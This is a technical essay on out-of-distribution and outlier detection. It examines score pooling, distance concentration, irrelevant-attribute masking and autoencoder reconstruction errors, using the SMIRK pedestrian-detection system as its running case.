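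Each α sets a cut-off that a share α of pure noise values would exceed. The numerator compares α with the share of observed values that exceed the cut-off, and the denominator adjusts for chance variation. HC is the largest value of this ratio across all the cut-offs.

Donoho and Jin prove that, as n grows, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test would, except exactly at the limit of what is detectable. It does this without knowing k and μ, which the best possible test needs. It has an advantage over the maximum when k is between the fourth root and the square root of n. For SMIRK's camera, that means 25 to 601 pixels, or a figure between about 34 and 170 metres away. If fewer values are shifted, the maximum does just as well in theory. These results are for very large n, and Donoho and Jin leave open how well they describe smaller samples.

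Shared background errors also undermine higher criticism (HC). Suppose a change in light raises every pixel's error by 0.0002, or only 0.04 of a pixel's standard deviation. The maximum error barely changes, but the share of pixels above the usual median rises from 50% to 51.6%. With so many pixels, this looks like overwhelming evidence of an object. If the search includes that cut-off, HC reaches about 19, whereas noise alone typically gives a little over 2. The formula assumes that pixel errors are independent, so a change in light shared by all of them is flagged as an object. The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites a later version for correlated noise.

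Real reconstruction errors also have longer tails than a normal distribution. An autoencoder may reconstruct the edge of a leaf or a lane marking badly in an ordinary image, and a detector that uses the maximum error would give that image a high score. Engineers therefore have to compare a new image's maximum error with the maxima of inlier images, which may be much higher than they would be with normally distributed noise.

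### Tests with real images

Pooling reduces a map of local errors to one score for the image. Measuring its effect requires keeping the map fixed and changing only the pooling, so comparing a detector that processes patches with one that processes whole images is not enough. *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) reports that an autoencoder trained on quarters of radar images outperformed one trained on whole images. But its reconstruction score averages the errors of all four quarters, which dilutes a local error exactly as much as averaging over the whole image. Any improvement in that score must therefore come from the different training.

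Stoian, Croitoru and colleagues (2026), in *MADJEPA*, made the controlled comparison on medical images. Their detector learns from healthy patients to predict the features of hidden parts of an image, and it produces a map of where the predictions fail. They pooled the same maps in two ways:

| Images | AUROC with mean | AUROC with maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI scans | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| Microscope images of tissue | 0.820 | 0.783 |

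The maximum worked better than the mean on the brain scans and worse on the tissue images. This fits the theory if a tumour occupies a limited part of a brain scan while diseased tissue can fill much of a microscope image, but Stoian and colleagues did not break down the results by size. On their validation images, the maximum also worked better for liver and retinal scans, while the mean worked better for chest X-rays. The mean still did fairly well on the brain scans, so dilution was much milder there than in the example of the figure at 25 metres.

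Liang and Osorio Rivera found that INP-Former tended to give higher anomaly scores to pictures with larger defects. The rank correlation between a defect's area and its picture's score was 0.53 on MVTec AD and 0.79 on VisA, another collection of product photographs. They had expected large defects to be harder to detect, because INP-Former uses the normal parts of each picture as a reference and a large defect leaves fewer of them. On MVTec AD, 36% of the 250 pictures with the smallest defects scored below a threshold set two standard deviations above the average score of normal pictures. The analysis pools many kinds of product, which differ in both the size and the difficulty of their defects, so size may not explain the whole trend.

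Many detectors use neither the mean nor the maximum of the whole map. *StructCore* (2026) calls the maximum a common default but criticizes it for keeping only one extreme value and ignoring how the rest of the evidence is distributed. A compromise is to average only the highest errors. *Tensor-to-Tensor Models with Fast Iterated Sum Features* (2025) uses an autoencoder and scores each image by the average of the ten highest of its 784 local errors.

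The benefit of this compromise varies. In *AnomalyDINO* (2024), a detector that had seen one normal example of each product reached an AUROC of 0.856 on VisA with the mean of the highest 1% of patch scores, compared with 0.824 with the maximum. On MVTec AD, *Hyper-FSAD* (2026) reports almost no difference (0.965 versus 0.963) and keeps the maximum because the best percentage depends on the image resolution and the size of the anomaly. Averaging the ten highest patch scores did worse than either.

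The size of the anomaly would also matter for SMIRK's camera. Averaging only the highest 1% of errors in its image would still include 3,610 pixels, more than three times the area of the figure at 25 metres. The figure would therefore make up at most 31% of the pixels averaged, a hundred times its share of the whole image. At 80 metres, it would make up at most 3%. The rest would be the background pixels that the autoencoder reproduced worst.

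## What the survey of high-dimensional outlier detection says

To explain why the background dwarfed the shapes, Borg and colleagues cited *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (2012). In it, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel complain that people use "curse of dimensionality" for very different difficulties, including the tendency of distances to become similar, irrelevant attributes that conceal relevant ones, and slow computation. The mathematician Richard Bellman had used the term in 1961 for a problem in estimating functions of many variables, and by the late 1990s database researchers were already calling it vague.

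*Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, 2012), a conference tutorial on the same subject by the same three authors, sets out the theorems, simulations and open problems. It deals with numerical data in which each item is a list of values, one for each attribute, so an item with 100 attributes is a point in a 100-dimensional space. The methods are unsupervised, meaning nobody has labelled the outliers in advance, and most rely on distances between points or on how densely the points lie. The tutorial does not cover autoencoders.

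### Detectors based on distance and density

The simplest detectors measure how isolated a point is. Some count a point as an outlier if only a small percentage of the other points lie within a fixed radius of it. Others score a point by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k might be 50.

These scores can be misleading when the data contain both tight and loose groups. A point just outside a tight group may be closer to its neighbours than ordinary members of a loose group are to theirs, so any threshold low enough to flag that point also flags the loose group.

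The local outlier factor (LOF) avoids this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. In slightly simplified form:

density(p) = 1 / (average distance from p to its k nearest neighbours)

LOF(p) = (average density of those neighbours) / density(p)

If a point is 3 units from its neighbours on average, and they are 1 unit from theirs, the densities are 1/3 and 1, and the LOF is 3. A value near 1 means that the point's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', and a value far above 1 marks an outlier. The full definition also replaces very short distances with slightly longer ones, which makes the score less erratic inside dense groups. Zimek and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far above 1 a value must be to mark an outlier.

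### When distances become nearly equal

All these scores depend on some points being clearly nearer than others. *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) proved that this contrast can disappear as dimensions are added, an effect known as distance concentration.

Their theorem concerns a fixed number of data points, all drawn from the same distribution, and a query point chosen independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point, and let Dmin and Dmax be the distances to the nearest and farthest points. Suppose that, for some positive constant p,

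Var(Dᵖ / E[Dᵖ]) → 0

as the number of dimensions grows, where E is the average and Var the variance. Then, for every ε > 0,

P(Dmax ≤ (1 + ε) · Dmin) → 1

The condition means that the distances vary less relative to their average as the number of dimensions grows. When it holds, and there are enough dimensions, the farthest point is almost certainly less than, say, 1% farther away than the nearest.

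Two random points with independent coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1, illustrate how this happens. Each dimension adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance between them, so the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The random variations in these contributions partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the distance stays almost constant.

| Dimensions | Average distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of average |
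|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.24 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 12.9 | 0.24 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 40.8 | 0.24 | 0.6% |

The differences between distances therefore don't shrink in absolute terms. They become small only next to an average that keeps growing.

Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniformly distributed points to see how quickly the contrast between the nearest and farthest distances fades as dimensions are added. In one dimension, the farthest point was around ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. This ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller in 10 dimensions, and in 20 dimensions it was only four.

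Distances can lose contrast even when the dimensions aren't independent. In another simulation, every dimension was correlated with every other and each new one varied more than the last, yet the contrast faded almost as fast as with independent dimensions. It did not fade when the points lay on a two-dimensional plane, because the extra coordinates then added no information. Durrant and Kabán later proved the converse of the theorem in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*. Their result helps identify data whose distances keep their contrast in any number of dimensions.

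### Groups that stay apart

An outlier detector needs contrast between points from one distribution and something different, and the theorem does not rule that out. The detector does not need contrast among the points from that distribution.

Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger (1999), in *Density-Based Indexing for Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Queries*, studied data made up of several clusters, each with its own normal distribution. They call two clusters pairwise stable if, as dimensions are added, squared distances within a cluster concentrate around one value while squared distances between the clusters concentrate around a value larger by a constant factor. They prove that when clusters are pairwise stable, a point's nearest neighbour almost certainly belongs to its own cluster. The members of that cluster are all about equally far from the point, so which one is nearest may still mean little.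 But more dimensions make it easier to tell the clusters apart, and the paper states that "there is no 'curse of dimensionality' in this case".

Whether clusters are stable depends on how far apart their centres are. Suppose two clusters both have standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. The average squared distance between two members of the same cluster is 2σ²d. For members of different clusters, it is 2σ²d plus the squared distance between the centres. If the centres differ by σ in every dimension, that adds σ²d, so the between-cluster average is 1.5 times the within-cluster average for any d. If the centres are only 2σ apart in total, that adds 4σ² for any d, so the ratio is 1 + 2/d, which falls from 1.2 in ten dimensions to 1.004 in 500.

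Bennett and colleagues tested both situations with ten clusters and 250 queries. When the centres moved apart fast enough as the number of dimensions grew, their search found the two nearest neighbours after reading a single cluster, even in 500 dimensions. When the centres stayed 2σ apart, the search had to read more and more of the database as dimensions increased.

*The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele et al., 2022) later also showed that, under certain conditions, noisy data are still likely to give the true neighbours even when distances concentrate.

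### A planted outlier

Zimek and colleagues ran simulations to separate the effect of many dimensions from that of irrelevant ones. They drew 100,000 points with coordinates from either a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or a standard normal distribution. They varied the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,000 and scored the points by local outlier factor (LOF) with 50 neighbours. Without an outlier, the distances concentrated as the theorem predicts.

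They then planted one outlier in each dataset, with the value 0.9 in every dimension of the uniform data and a value two standard deviations from the mean in every dimension of the normal data. Neither value is remarkable in a single dimension. A fifth of uniform values are at least as far from the middle as 0.9, and about 4.6% of normal values are more than two standard deviations from the mean.

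The outlier nevertheless stood out more as dimensions were added. In d dimensions, the squared distance from the centre averages d for points in the normal data, with a standard deviation of √(2d), while for the outlier it is 4d. The outlier is therefore 3d/√(2d), or about 2.1 × √d, standard deviations above the average, which comes to 6.7 in ten dimensions, 21 in 100 and 67 in 1,000.

Concentration makes the outlier easier to detect here. As d grows, distances between ordinary points gather around √(2d) and distances from the outlier to ordinary points gather around √(5d), so the two sets of distances overlap less and less. The outlier's LOF approaches √(5/2), or about 1.58, while the LOF of ordinary points approaches 1. With enough dimensions, no ordinary point comes near 1.58, so even this modest score is enough to identify the outlier.

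In the next simulation, Zimek and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions at 100 and made the outlier unusual in only some of them. In the other dimensions, they drew its values from the same distribution as the other points. They found that these irrelevant attributes, which carry no information about whether the point is an outlier, can mask the outlier.

It is easiest to calculate how strong the masking is for the normal data, using distance from the centre instead of LOF. The following table estimates how many of the 100,000 ordinary points would lie farther from the centre than the outlier, assuming the outlier's irrelevant values contribute their average amount to its distance.

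| Dimensions in which the outlier is unusual | Ordinary points farther out, using all 100 dimensions | Using only the unusual dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14,500 | 125 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 2 |
| 20 | 13 | fewer than 1 |
| 30 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

In data with 100 dimensions, an outlier may be unusual in only ten. A detector that looked only at those ten dimensions would rank it among the three or so most extreme points, but with all 100 included it falls to about 2,400th, because random variation in the other 90 hides it. An outlier that is unusual in 30 dimensions still stands out despite the 70 irrelevant ones, so the harm depends on the balance between signal and noise, not simply on the number of dimensions.

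Zimek and colleagues conclude that concentration itself "is not the main problem for mining high-dimensional data". Dimensions in which an outlier deviates add information that makes it easier to find, while irrelevant dimensions can hide it. The simulations support this well, but only for clean data in which the dimensions are independent and all the ordinary points come from a single distribution.

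All three had already separated the two difficulties in an earlier paper with other researchers, *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Houle, Kriegel and colleagues, 2010). It observes that many publications seem to confuse distances being hard to tell apart with the presence of irrelevant attributes, although either can occur without the other. The paper also notes that the reassuring result of Bennett and colleagues assumes that all dimensions help to distinguish the clusters.

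### Eight problems

The tutorial divides the curse of dimensionality into eight problems for outlier detection:

1. Concentration of scores: when attributes are independent and similarly distributed, distances gather closely around their average. This causes numerical difficulties and makes a detector's settings hard to choose.
2. Noise attributes: a high proportion of irrelevant attributes can mask the distances that matter.
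3. Definition of reference sets: a detector that compares a point with its neighbours has to know which attributes to use when looking for them. But it may need the neighbours to work out which attributes are relevant.
4. Bias of scores: distances grow as attributes are added, so a score based on 50 attributes tends to be higher than one based on five. The two are not comparable without suitable normalisation.
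5. Interpretation and contrast of scores: scores may put the points in a sensible order and still be almost identical, which can make it virtually impossible to choose a threshold.
6. Exponential search space: d attributes have 2ᵈ possible subsets, so 100 attributes have about 10³⁰. No program can check them all.
7. Data-snooping bias: with enough subsets to choose from, a search can find one in which any given point looks like an outlier.
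8. Hubness: in high-dimensional data, a few points called hubs are often among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while antihubs are near neighbours of hardly any. Antihubs may get high outlier scores without being unusual. Hubs are rare and might count as outliers in a probabilistic sense, although they are central.

Concentration harms distance thresholds more than distance rankings. In 10,000 dimensions, uniformly distributed points are 40.8 units apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Increasing the search radius around a typical point by just 4%, from 40 to 41.6, would take it from including almost none of the other points to including almost all of them. The order of the distances can still be informative, so Houle and colleagues measured similarity by counting how many nearest neighbours two points share. This measure uses only the ranking, and they found it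 more robust in high dimensions than the distances themselves.

The data-snooping problem follows from a short calculation. A normally distributed value lies within three standard deviations of its mean about 99.73% of the time. If d attributes are independent, a point is within that range in all of them with probability 0.9973ᵈ:

| Attributes | Points within three standard deviations in every attribute |
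|---|---|
| 10 | 97.3% |
| 100 | 76.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% |

With 1,000 attributes, more than 93% of ordinary points are extreme in at least one, so a detector that applied the usual three-standard-deviation rule to each point's most extreme attribute would flag nearly every point. Zimek and colleagues recommend proper statistical tests. One safeguard is to choose a few candidate subsets of attributes without knowing which point the detector will evaluate.

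When data contain irrelevant attributes, it is worth searching for the relevant ones, but a wider search produces more false discoveries.

### Searching all attributes or subsets of them

Zimek and colleagues divide the specialised detectors into two families. Full-space methods look for outliers using all the attributes. Subspace methods look for points that are outliers in some subset of the attributes, called a subspace, which may differ from point to point.

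Many full-space methods are designed mainly to save time. Some use random projections, which replace the original attributes with a smaller number of random combinations of them. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved that suitable projections almost preserve the distances between points. The number of combinations needed depends on the number of points and the permitted error, but not on the original number of attributes. Random projections make the search for neighbours faster, but because they preserve distances, they also preserve any masking by irrelevant attributes.

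Other full-space methods are designed to make the outlier score itself more reliable. Angle-based outlier detection draws lines from each point to pairs of other points and measures how much the angle between the lines varies from pair to pair. A point in the middle of the data has others in every direction, so the angles vary widely, whereas the others all lie in roughly the same direction from a remote point, so the angles vary little. Angles are more stable than distances in high dimensions, but the exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, so doubling the data set makes it eight times slower. Faster approximations exist.

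Feature bagging runs a detector such as LOF on several random subsets of attributes and combines the results. The tutorial counts it as a full-space method because it does not try to discover which attributes are relevant.

Research on full-space methods continued after the survey. *CFOF* (Angiulli, 2019) proves that a new outlier score does not concentrate in Euclidean space, however many dimensions there are. But a score that does not concentrate can still include irrelevant attributes.

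Subspace methods try to leave those attributes out. The first such method for high-dimensional data, by Aggarwal and Yu in 2001, divides the range of each attribute into intervals and looks for combinations of intervals that contain unexpectedly few points. With ten intervals per attribute, 100 attributes give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, nearly all of which must be empty in any real data set. The method therefore considers only a few attributes at a time and searches with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising candidates. This search may miss important outliers.

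Searching instead for the subset of attributes in which a point is farthest from its neighbours doesn't work with ordinary distances, because adding an attribute can never bring two points closer together. The search therefore always returns the full set of attributes. One later method divides out the effect of the number of attributes, but it has to examine every subset up to a chosen size, which risks data snooping.

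*Outlier Detection in Axis-Parallel Subspaces of High Dimensional Data* (Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, 2009) describes subspace outlier detection (SOD), which avoids searching through all the subsets of attributes. For each point, SOD takes a set of neighbours, finds the attributes in which they closely agree, and measures how far the point deviates from them in those attributes alone. If the neighbours have nearly the same values in attributes 3 and 8 but vary widely elsewhere, only deviations in those two attributes count.

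The difficulty is finding suitable neighbours. SOD chooses them by how many near neighbours they share with the point. This should be more robust than using raw distance, but it still depends on an initial search that uses all the attributes. If irrelevant attributes distort that search badly enough, SOD may select the wrong subspace.

HiCS (high contrast subspaces), a 2012 method, selects subsets of attributes before it scores any point. It looks for attributes that depend on one another, such as height and weight, and then combines each point's LOF scores from the selected subsets. This can reveal a point whose height and weight are each ordinary but unusual in combination. Zimek and colleagues praise its careful treatment of subspace selection but object that it combines scores from subspaces of different sizes without normalising them. They raise similar objections to the other subspace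 methods, each of which deals with some of the eight problems but not others.

Zimek and colleagues warn that reducing the number of attributes once for the whole data set, then running an ordinary detector, is likely to fail when different outliers are unusual in different subspaces. A common tool for this kind of reduction is principal component analysis, which keeps only the combinations of attributes along which the data vary most.

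Suppose one outlier is unusual only in attributes 3 and 4, and another only in attributes 71 and 72. A single reduction has to preserve all four attributes to keep both outliers visible, and with enough different outliers it has to preserve nearly every attribute. Principal component analysis also bases its combinations of attributes on the variation of the whole data set, and one outlier among 100,000 points usually contributes very little to that variation. It may therefore discard the attributes in which that point is unusual, and a detector that uses only the reduced data cannot find it.

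## Whether the curse of dimensionality explains the failure

Borg and colleagues give their explanation in a single sentence. They find the whole-image failure "in line with" how the curse of dimensionality affects anomaly detection in general, because the background dwarfs the anomalies. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A camera image consists of very many values.
2. Nearly all of them are irrelevant to whether the object is strange.
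3. In the reconstruction error, the irrelevant values mask the relevant ones.
4. This masking is what the 2012 survey calls the curse of dimensionality.

The curse of dimensionality explains the failure only if masking occurs, because the large number of values in an image explains little by itself. Masking is plausible for SMIRK, but nobody has measured it.

### The number of values

SMIRK's camera image has 360,960 pixels, or 1,082,880 values in colour, but there is weak evidence that this size alone did not cause the failure. Reconstruction error over whole images looked promising for detecting fog and nightfall, even though a foggy image has as many values as a clear one. Fog alters most of the pixels, so it resembles the planted outlier that deviated in every dimension and stood out more as dimensions were added. The evidence is weak because the engineers published no figures for fog.

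The results on crops are also evidence against the curse of dimensionality as the explanation. Each crop still had an estimated 30,700 values. If those values were independent and uniformly distributed, the distances between random crops would have a standard deviation of only 0.3% of their average, compared with 0.06% for full colour images. Distances would be heavily concentrated in both cases, yet the autoencoder rejected every shape it received as a crop.

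Cropping changed the object's share of the picture much more than it changed the number of values. If the whole images were in colour and at full resolution, cropping cut the number of values by a factor of about 35. For a figure 25 metres away, it raised the figure's share of the picture by a factor of about 160, assuming the figure fills half the crop.

A calculation with normally distributed data shows why the share of relevant dimensions matters. Suppose an outlier lies two standard deviations from the mean in a tenth of its dimensions and is ordinary in the rest. Its squared distance from the centre is 0.7 standard deviations above average with 10 dimensions, 2.1 with 100 and 21 with 10,000. If the dimensions are independent, adding more of them makes the outlier harder to find only if the number of relevant dimensions grows more slowly than the square root of the total.

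*Generalized and Efficient Outlier Detection for Spatial, Temporal, and High-Dimensional Data Mining* (Schubert, 2013), by a co-author of the survey, gives two further reasons not to blame distance concentration. The proofs of concentration describe what happens as the number of dimensions approaches infinity, and they assume that all the data come from one distribution, in which case there would be no real outliers to find.

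### Correlated pixels and intrinsic dimension

The number of pixels overstates the dimension of a set of images because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The number of variables needed to describe the images, called the intrinsic dimension, is far smaller. Schubert illustrates this with data whose two attributes are always equal. Every distance is √2 times the distance in one attribute, so the second attribute adds no information.

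Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension from how quickly a point gains neighbours as the search radius grows. If doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by eight, the data are locally three-dimensional, because 2³ = 8. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a method of this kind in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Their estimates for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values each, were between 26 and 43. They checked the method on pictures from an image generator with 128 input numbers. When they let only ten of these vary, the estimate was close to ten.

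Pope and colleagues also resized generated pictures of two dog breeds from 16 to 256 pixels a side. This multiplied the number of values in each picture by 256 but had little or no effect on how many examples a classifier needed to learn to distinguish the breeds. For well-lit photographs, *3L-D* (2026) reports an intrinsic dimension of only two or three. That may be too low, because the estimators tend to underestimate high dimensions.

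Concentration should depend on the intrinsic dimension, not on the pixel count. In *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, Anderberg, Bailey, Zimek and colleagues (2024) state more generally that most difficulties with high-dimensional data do not depend directly on the number of attributes. Their detector, DAO, adjusts for the intrinsic dimension around each point. In tests on more than 800 datasets, it outperformed LOF and two other standard detectors.

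SMIRK's images probably have a very low intrinsic dimension, because little changes in them besides the figure and the clouds. This further weakens the case for concentration. Masking is still possible, because the reconstruction error sums the errors over all the pixels, however few variables determine the image. But it would be more surprising, because an autoencoder should easily reproduce a background that varies so little.

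### Irrelevant pixels

The background in SMIRK's images closely resembles the irrelevant attributes in the simulations by Zimek and colleagues, because the simulator shows the same road and fields behind a cone as behind a pedestrian. When an object 25 metres away covers 0.31% of the image, irrelevant pixels outnumber relevant ones by about 320 to 1.

The relevant pixels change from image to image. A patch of road on the left matters when a cone stands there, but not when the cone is on the right. The engineers therefore could not delete the same set of pixels from every image. Subspace methods address the same difficulty in numerical data. In SMIRK, the bounding box identifies the relevant pixels.

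### When irrelevant pixels mask an object

Irrelevant pixels can hide an object only if their errors vary from image to image. Schubert notes that adding attributes that are zero for every point does not significantly affect the results. Background pixels are just as harmless if the autoencoder reconstructs them equally well in every image. Suppose the background always contributes 0.00100 to the whole-image error, and a shape adds 0.00006. The shape raises the score by 6%, but a threshold of 0.00103 would detect every such shape with no false alarms.

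A large background is therefore not enough to explain the failure. Schubert describes the harm from high dimensionality as roughly a "signal to noise" problem, and SMIRK's background contained little noise. The whole-image errors of inliers may have varied because of the clouds, or because pedestrians covered more pixels when they were close. Borg and colleagues do not report how much these errors varied, so this premise is untested.

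Tests on other data confirm that irrelevant attributes can harm anomaly detection. ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detectors, includes a test that adds attributes of pure noise. According to *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), adding half as many noise attributes as original attributes can lower the AUROC of unsupervised detectors by up to about 10%. SMIRK's images have a far higher proportion of irrelevant values, but most of these come from a nearly constant background, not noise.

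### What the term covers

Masking counts as the curse of dimensionality if the term includes irrelevant attributes that conceal relevant information, as it does for Zimek and colleagues. Borg and colleagues describe this problem when they write that the background dwarfs the anomalies, and they do not mention distance concentration in their explanation. The citation is therefore appropriate, but the term is so broad that readers could easily conclude that the method failed because images have too many values.

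Only some of the eight problems described in the survey apply to an autoencoder, which scores an image by its pixel errors instead of its distance from other images.

| Problem | Applies to pixel errors? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of scores | By analogy | Averages of many independent errors also cluster tightly, but this makes an outlier easier to detect |
| Noise attributes | Yes | Varying background errors can hide the object's error |
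| Definition of reference sets | By analogy | An autoencoder needs no neighbours, but a detector must locate the object to know which pixels matter |
| Bias of scores | In part | Averaging corrects for the number of pixels, but errors still vary more between small crops |
| Interpretation and contrast of scores | Yes | Inliers and outliers may have almost equal errors, which makes it hard to choose a threshold |
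| Exponential search space | By analogy | An image has a vast number of pixel subsets, but most objects occupy a single connected region |
| Data-snooping bias | If the detector searches many regions | An ordinary image may contain a region that looks strange by chance |
| Hubness | No | It concerns lists of nearest neighbours, which reconstruction error does not use |

Relevant attributes are much easier to find in images than in general numerical data, because a rectangle is usually enough to enclose an object. SMIRK's camera image has 2 to the power 360,960 subsets of pixels, but only about 33 billion rectangles (752 × 753 / 2 choices for the left and right edges, times 480 × 481 / 2 for the top and bottom). YOLOv5 selects one of these rectangles because its contents resemble a pedestrian, not because its reconstruction error is high, so the selection does not introduce data-snooping bias.

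*Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2023) reviews 25 general surveys published over two decades. Olteanu and colleagues found it "quite troublesome" that many of those published after 2012 ignored high dimensionality, discussed it only briefly or treated it purely as a matter of computing time. Two surveys from 2020 did draw on the work of Zimek and colleagues.

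### Distances and reconstruction errors

Masking can occur in any sum of squared differences if the irrelevant terms vary enough. It can therefore occur in an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is the squared Euclidean distance between an image and its copy, divided by the number of values. The survey itself deals with distances between data points, whereas SMIRK's score comes from a trained model. Olteanu and colleagues list the survey among those that mention neural networks only in passing or not at all.

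The main difference is that an autoencoder's copy adapts to each image. In the simulations, an irrelevant attribute adds all its variation to the distance from the centre. If an autoencoder copies a passing cloud, only the inaccuracies in the copy add to the error. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) makes the related argument that methods that learn a pattern typical of normal data suffer less from the curse than methods that estimate densities, because such patterns usually do not become much more complex as attributes are added. This may make normal images easier to learn, but an average over all pixels can still hide a local error.

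*VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (2026) argues that concentration can directly affect a model's anomaly score. In a variational autoencoder, the compressed values roughly follow a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Any score that changes only gradually with those values stays close to its average, and its typical deviation does not grow with the number of dimensions. The paper concludes that this makes normal and abnormal inputs harder to separate.

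That conclusion does not hold for every outlier, because a score outside the cluster is easier to notice when the inlier scores are tightly clustered. It also applies less clearly to SMIRK, which used an ordinary autoencoder and scored the reconstructed image instead of the compressed values.

### Compression before scoring

An autoencoder reduces the number of dimensions itself, but Olteanu and colleagues argue that methods of this kind still face the curse of dimensionality while they learn the reduction. It also compresses every image in the same way, which looks like the single, global reduction that Zimek and colleagues warn against.

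The warning that compression can hide outliers applies only partly to reconstruction error, which measures what the compression discarded. Suppose one attribute varies between 0 and 100, while another stays within about 0.1 of zero. A compression that keeps only the first attribute reduces the point (50, 3) to 50, which looks ordinary. But the reconstructed point is (50, 0), and its squared error of 9 is far above the usual 0.01 or so. The reconstruction error therefore reveals an outlier that a detector using only the compressed data would miss.

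Irrelevant attributes can still hide an unfamiliar image's extra error. Suppose the compression also discards 10,000 other attributes, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their squared errors add up to about 900 and vary by about 13 from point to point, so an extra squared error of 9 is hard to notice. Compression does not select the relevant pixels. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) similarly argues that methods that combine attributes into new ones are of limited use for removing irrelevant attributes, because calculating the new ones still requires all the originals.

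### What else cropping changed

Cropping changed what the autoencoder learned as well as what the score measured. Training reduces the average error over all the pixels, and a pedestrian 50 metres away covers only 0.08% of a whole image. An autoencoder trained on whole images can achieve a low error by copying the road and ignoring distant figures. It would then replace both pedestrians and shapes with empty road. Both would have large local errors, and a shape's error would not necessarily be larger than a pedestrian's. An autoencoder trained on crops has to learn what pedestrians look like to achieve a low error.

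In that case, irrelevant pixels would still be responsible for the failure, but through their effect on training. Engineers could test this by training an autoencoder on whole images and then averaging its errors only within the bounding box. If the shapes then had higher errors than pedestrians, averaging over the whole image had obscured the difference. Otherwise, the autoencoder had not learned to copy pedestrians better than shapes.

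## Other reasons why an unfamiliar image gets a low error

Dilution hides an object only if the autoencoder copies it badly, because a well-copied object has hardly any local error to dilute. In the separation formula, f · D / s, a small object has a small share of the image, f, while a well-copied object has a small extra local error, D.

The two problems need different remedies. In the earlier example, an object with a D of 0.02 that filled half of a crop had an AUROC of about 0.99. If its D were 0.0005 instead, the separation would be 0.08 and the AUROC about 0.52. Cropping would then help only if an autoencoder retrained on crops reconstructed the object less accurately.

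### Perfect copies far from the training data

Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder, whose layers only multiply and add, copies some points perfectly no matter how far they are from the training data. They call this out-of-bounds reconstruction. The proof builds on work by Bourlard and Kamp from 1988. For data centred on zero, it has four steps:

1. A linear autoencoder with a bottleneck of d values reaches its lowest training error when it does the same as principal component analysis. It then projects each point onto the d directions along which the training data vary most. Let these directions be the columns of a matrix V, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The copy of a point x, written as a row of numbers, is x̂ = xVVᵀ.
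2. Choose any d numbers c and combine the directions in those proportions, which gives the point a = cVᵀ.
3. The copy of this point is cVᵀVVᵀ. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix, the copy equals cVᵀ, which is a itself. The reconstruction error is therefore zero.
4. The numbers in c can be as large as one likes. Starting at the outer edge of the projected training points and moving outwards, a can get arbitrarily far from every training point while its error stays at zero.

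In their simplest example, all the training points lie on a diagonal line, where both coordinates are equal. Suppose the points run from (1, 1) to (3, 3). A bottleneck of one value is enough to copy them, because the encoder can store the average of the two coordinates and the decoder can output it twice.

| Point | Bottleneck value | Copy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), an inlier | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
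| (100, 100), far along the line | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 |
| (2, 3), just off the line | 2.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.25 |

The autoencoder reproduces the rule that the coordinates are equal, but its training error does not penalise it for applying the rule outside the range from 1 to 3.

Image autoencoders are not linear, and most use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. But the network may behave like a linear one beyond the edge of the training data, because no more units switch on or off there. In simulations with two-dimensional data, Bouman and Heskes found large areas of low error outside the training data. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, extrapolated less, but they produced a strip of low error between two clusters of training points.

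Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot move arbitrarily far along a line. Bouman and Heskes tested whether the problem still occurs by training autoencoders with a two-value bottleneck on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They decoded each pair of bottleneck values on a grid into a picture and measured how accurately the autoencoder copied it.

| Training digits | Constructed outlier | Its error | Lowest error of any training digit |
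|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | A shape resembling none of them | 0.014 | 8.47 |
| 0 and 1 | A mixture of both | 0.022 | 1.61 |

These errors must be sums over the 784 pixels, not averages, because the pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

The experiment proves that such outliers exist, but its search was biased towards finding them, because every candidate was an image the decoder had produced. Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment on the digits 4, 5 and 7, using the other seven digits as real outliers, and the autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.866. Widening the bottleneck from two values to nine raised this to 0.893. Most real outliers therefore had higher errors than most inliers, though the result depended on the digit. The wider autoencoder reproduced a 1 with little error and an 8 with a large error. Yamaç and colleagues explain that combining features of 4, 5 and 7 can produce something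 close to a 1.

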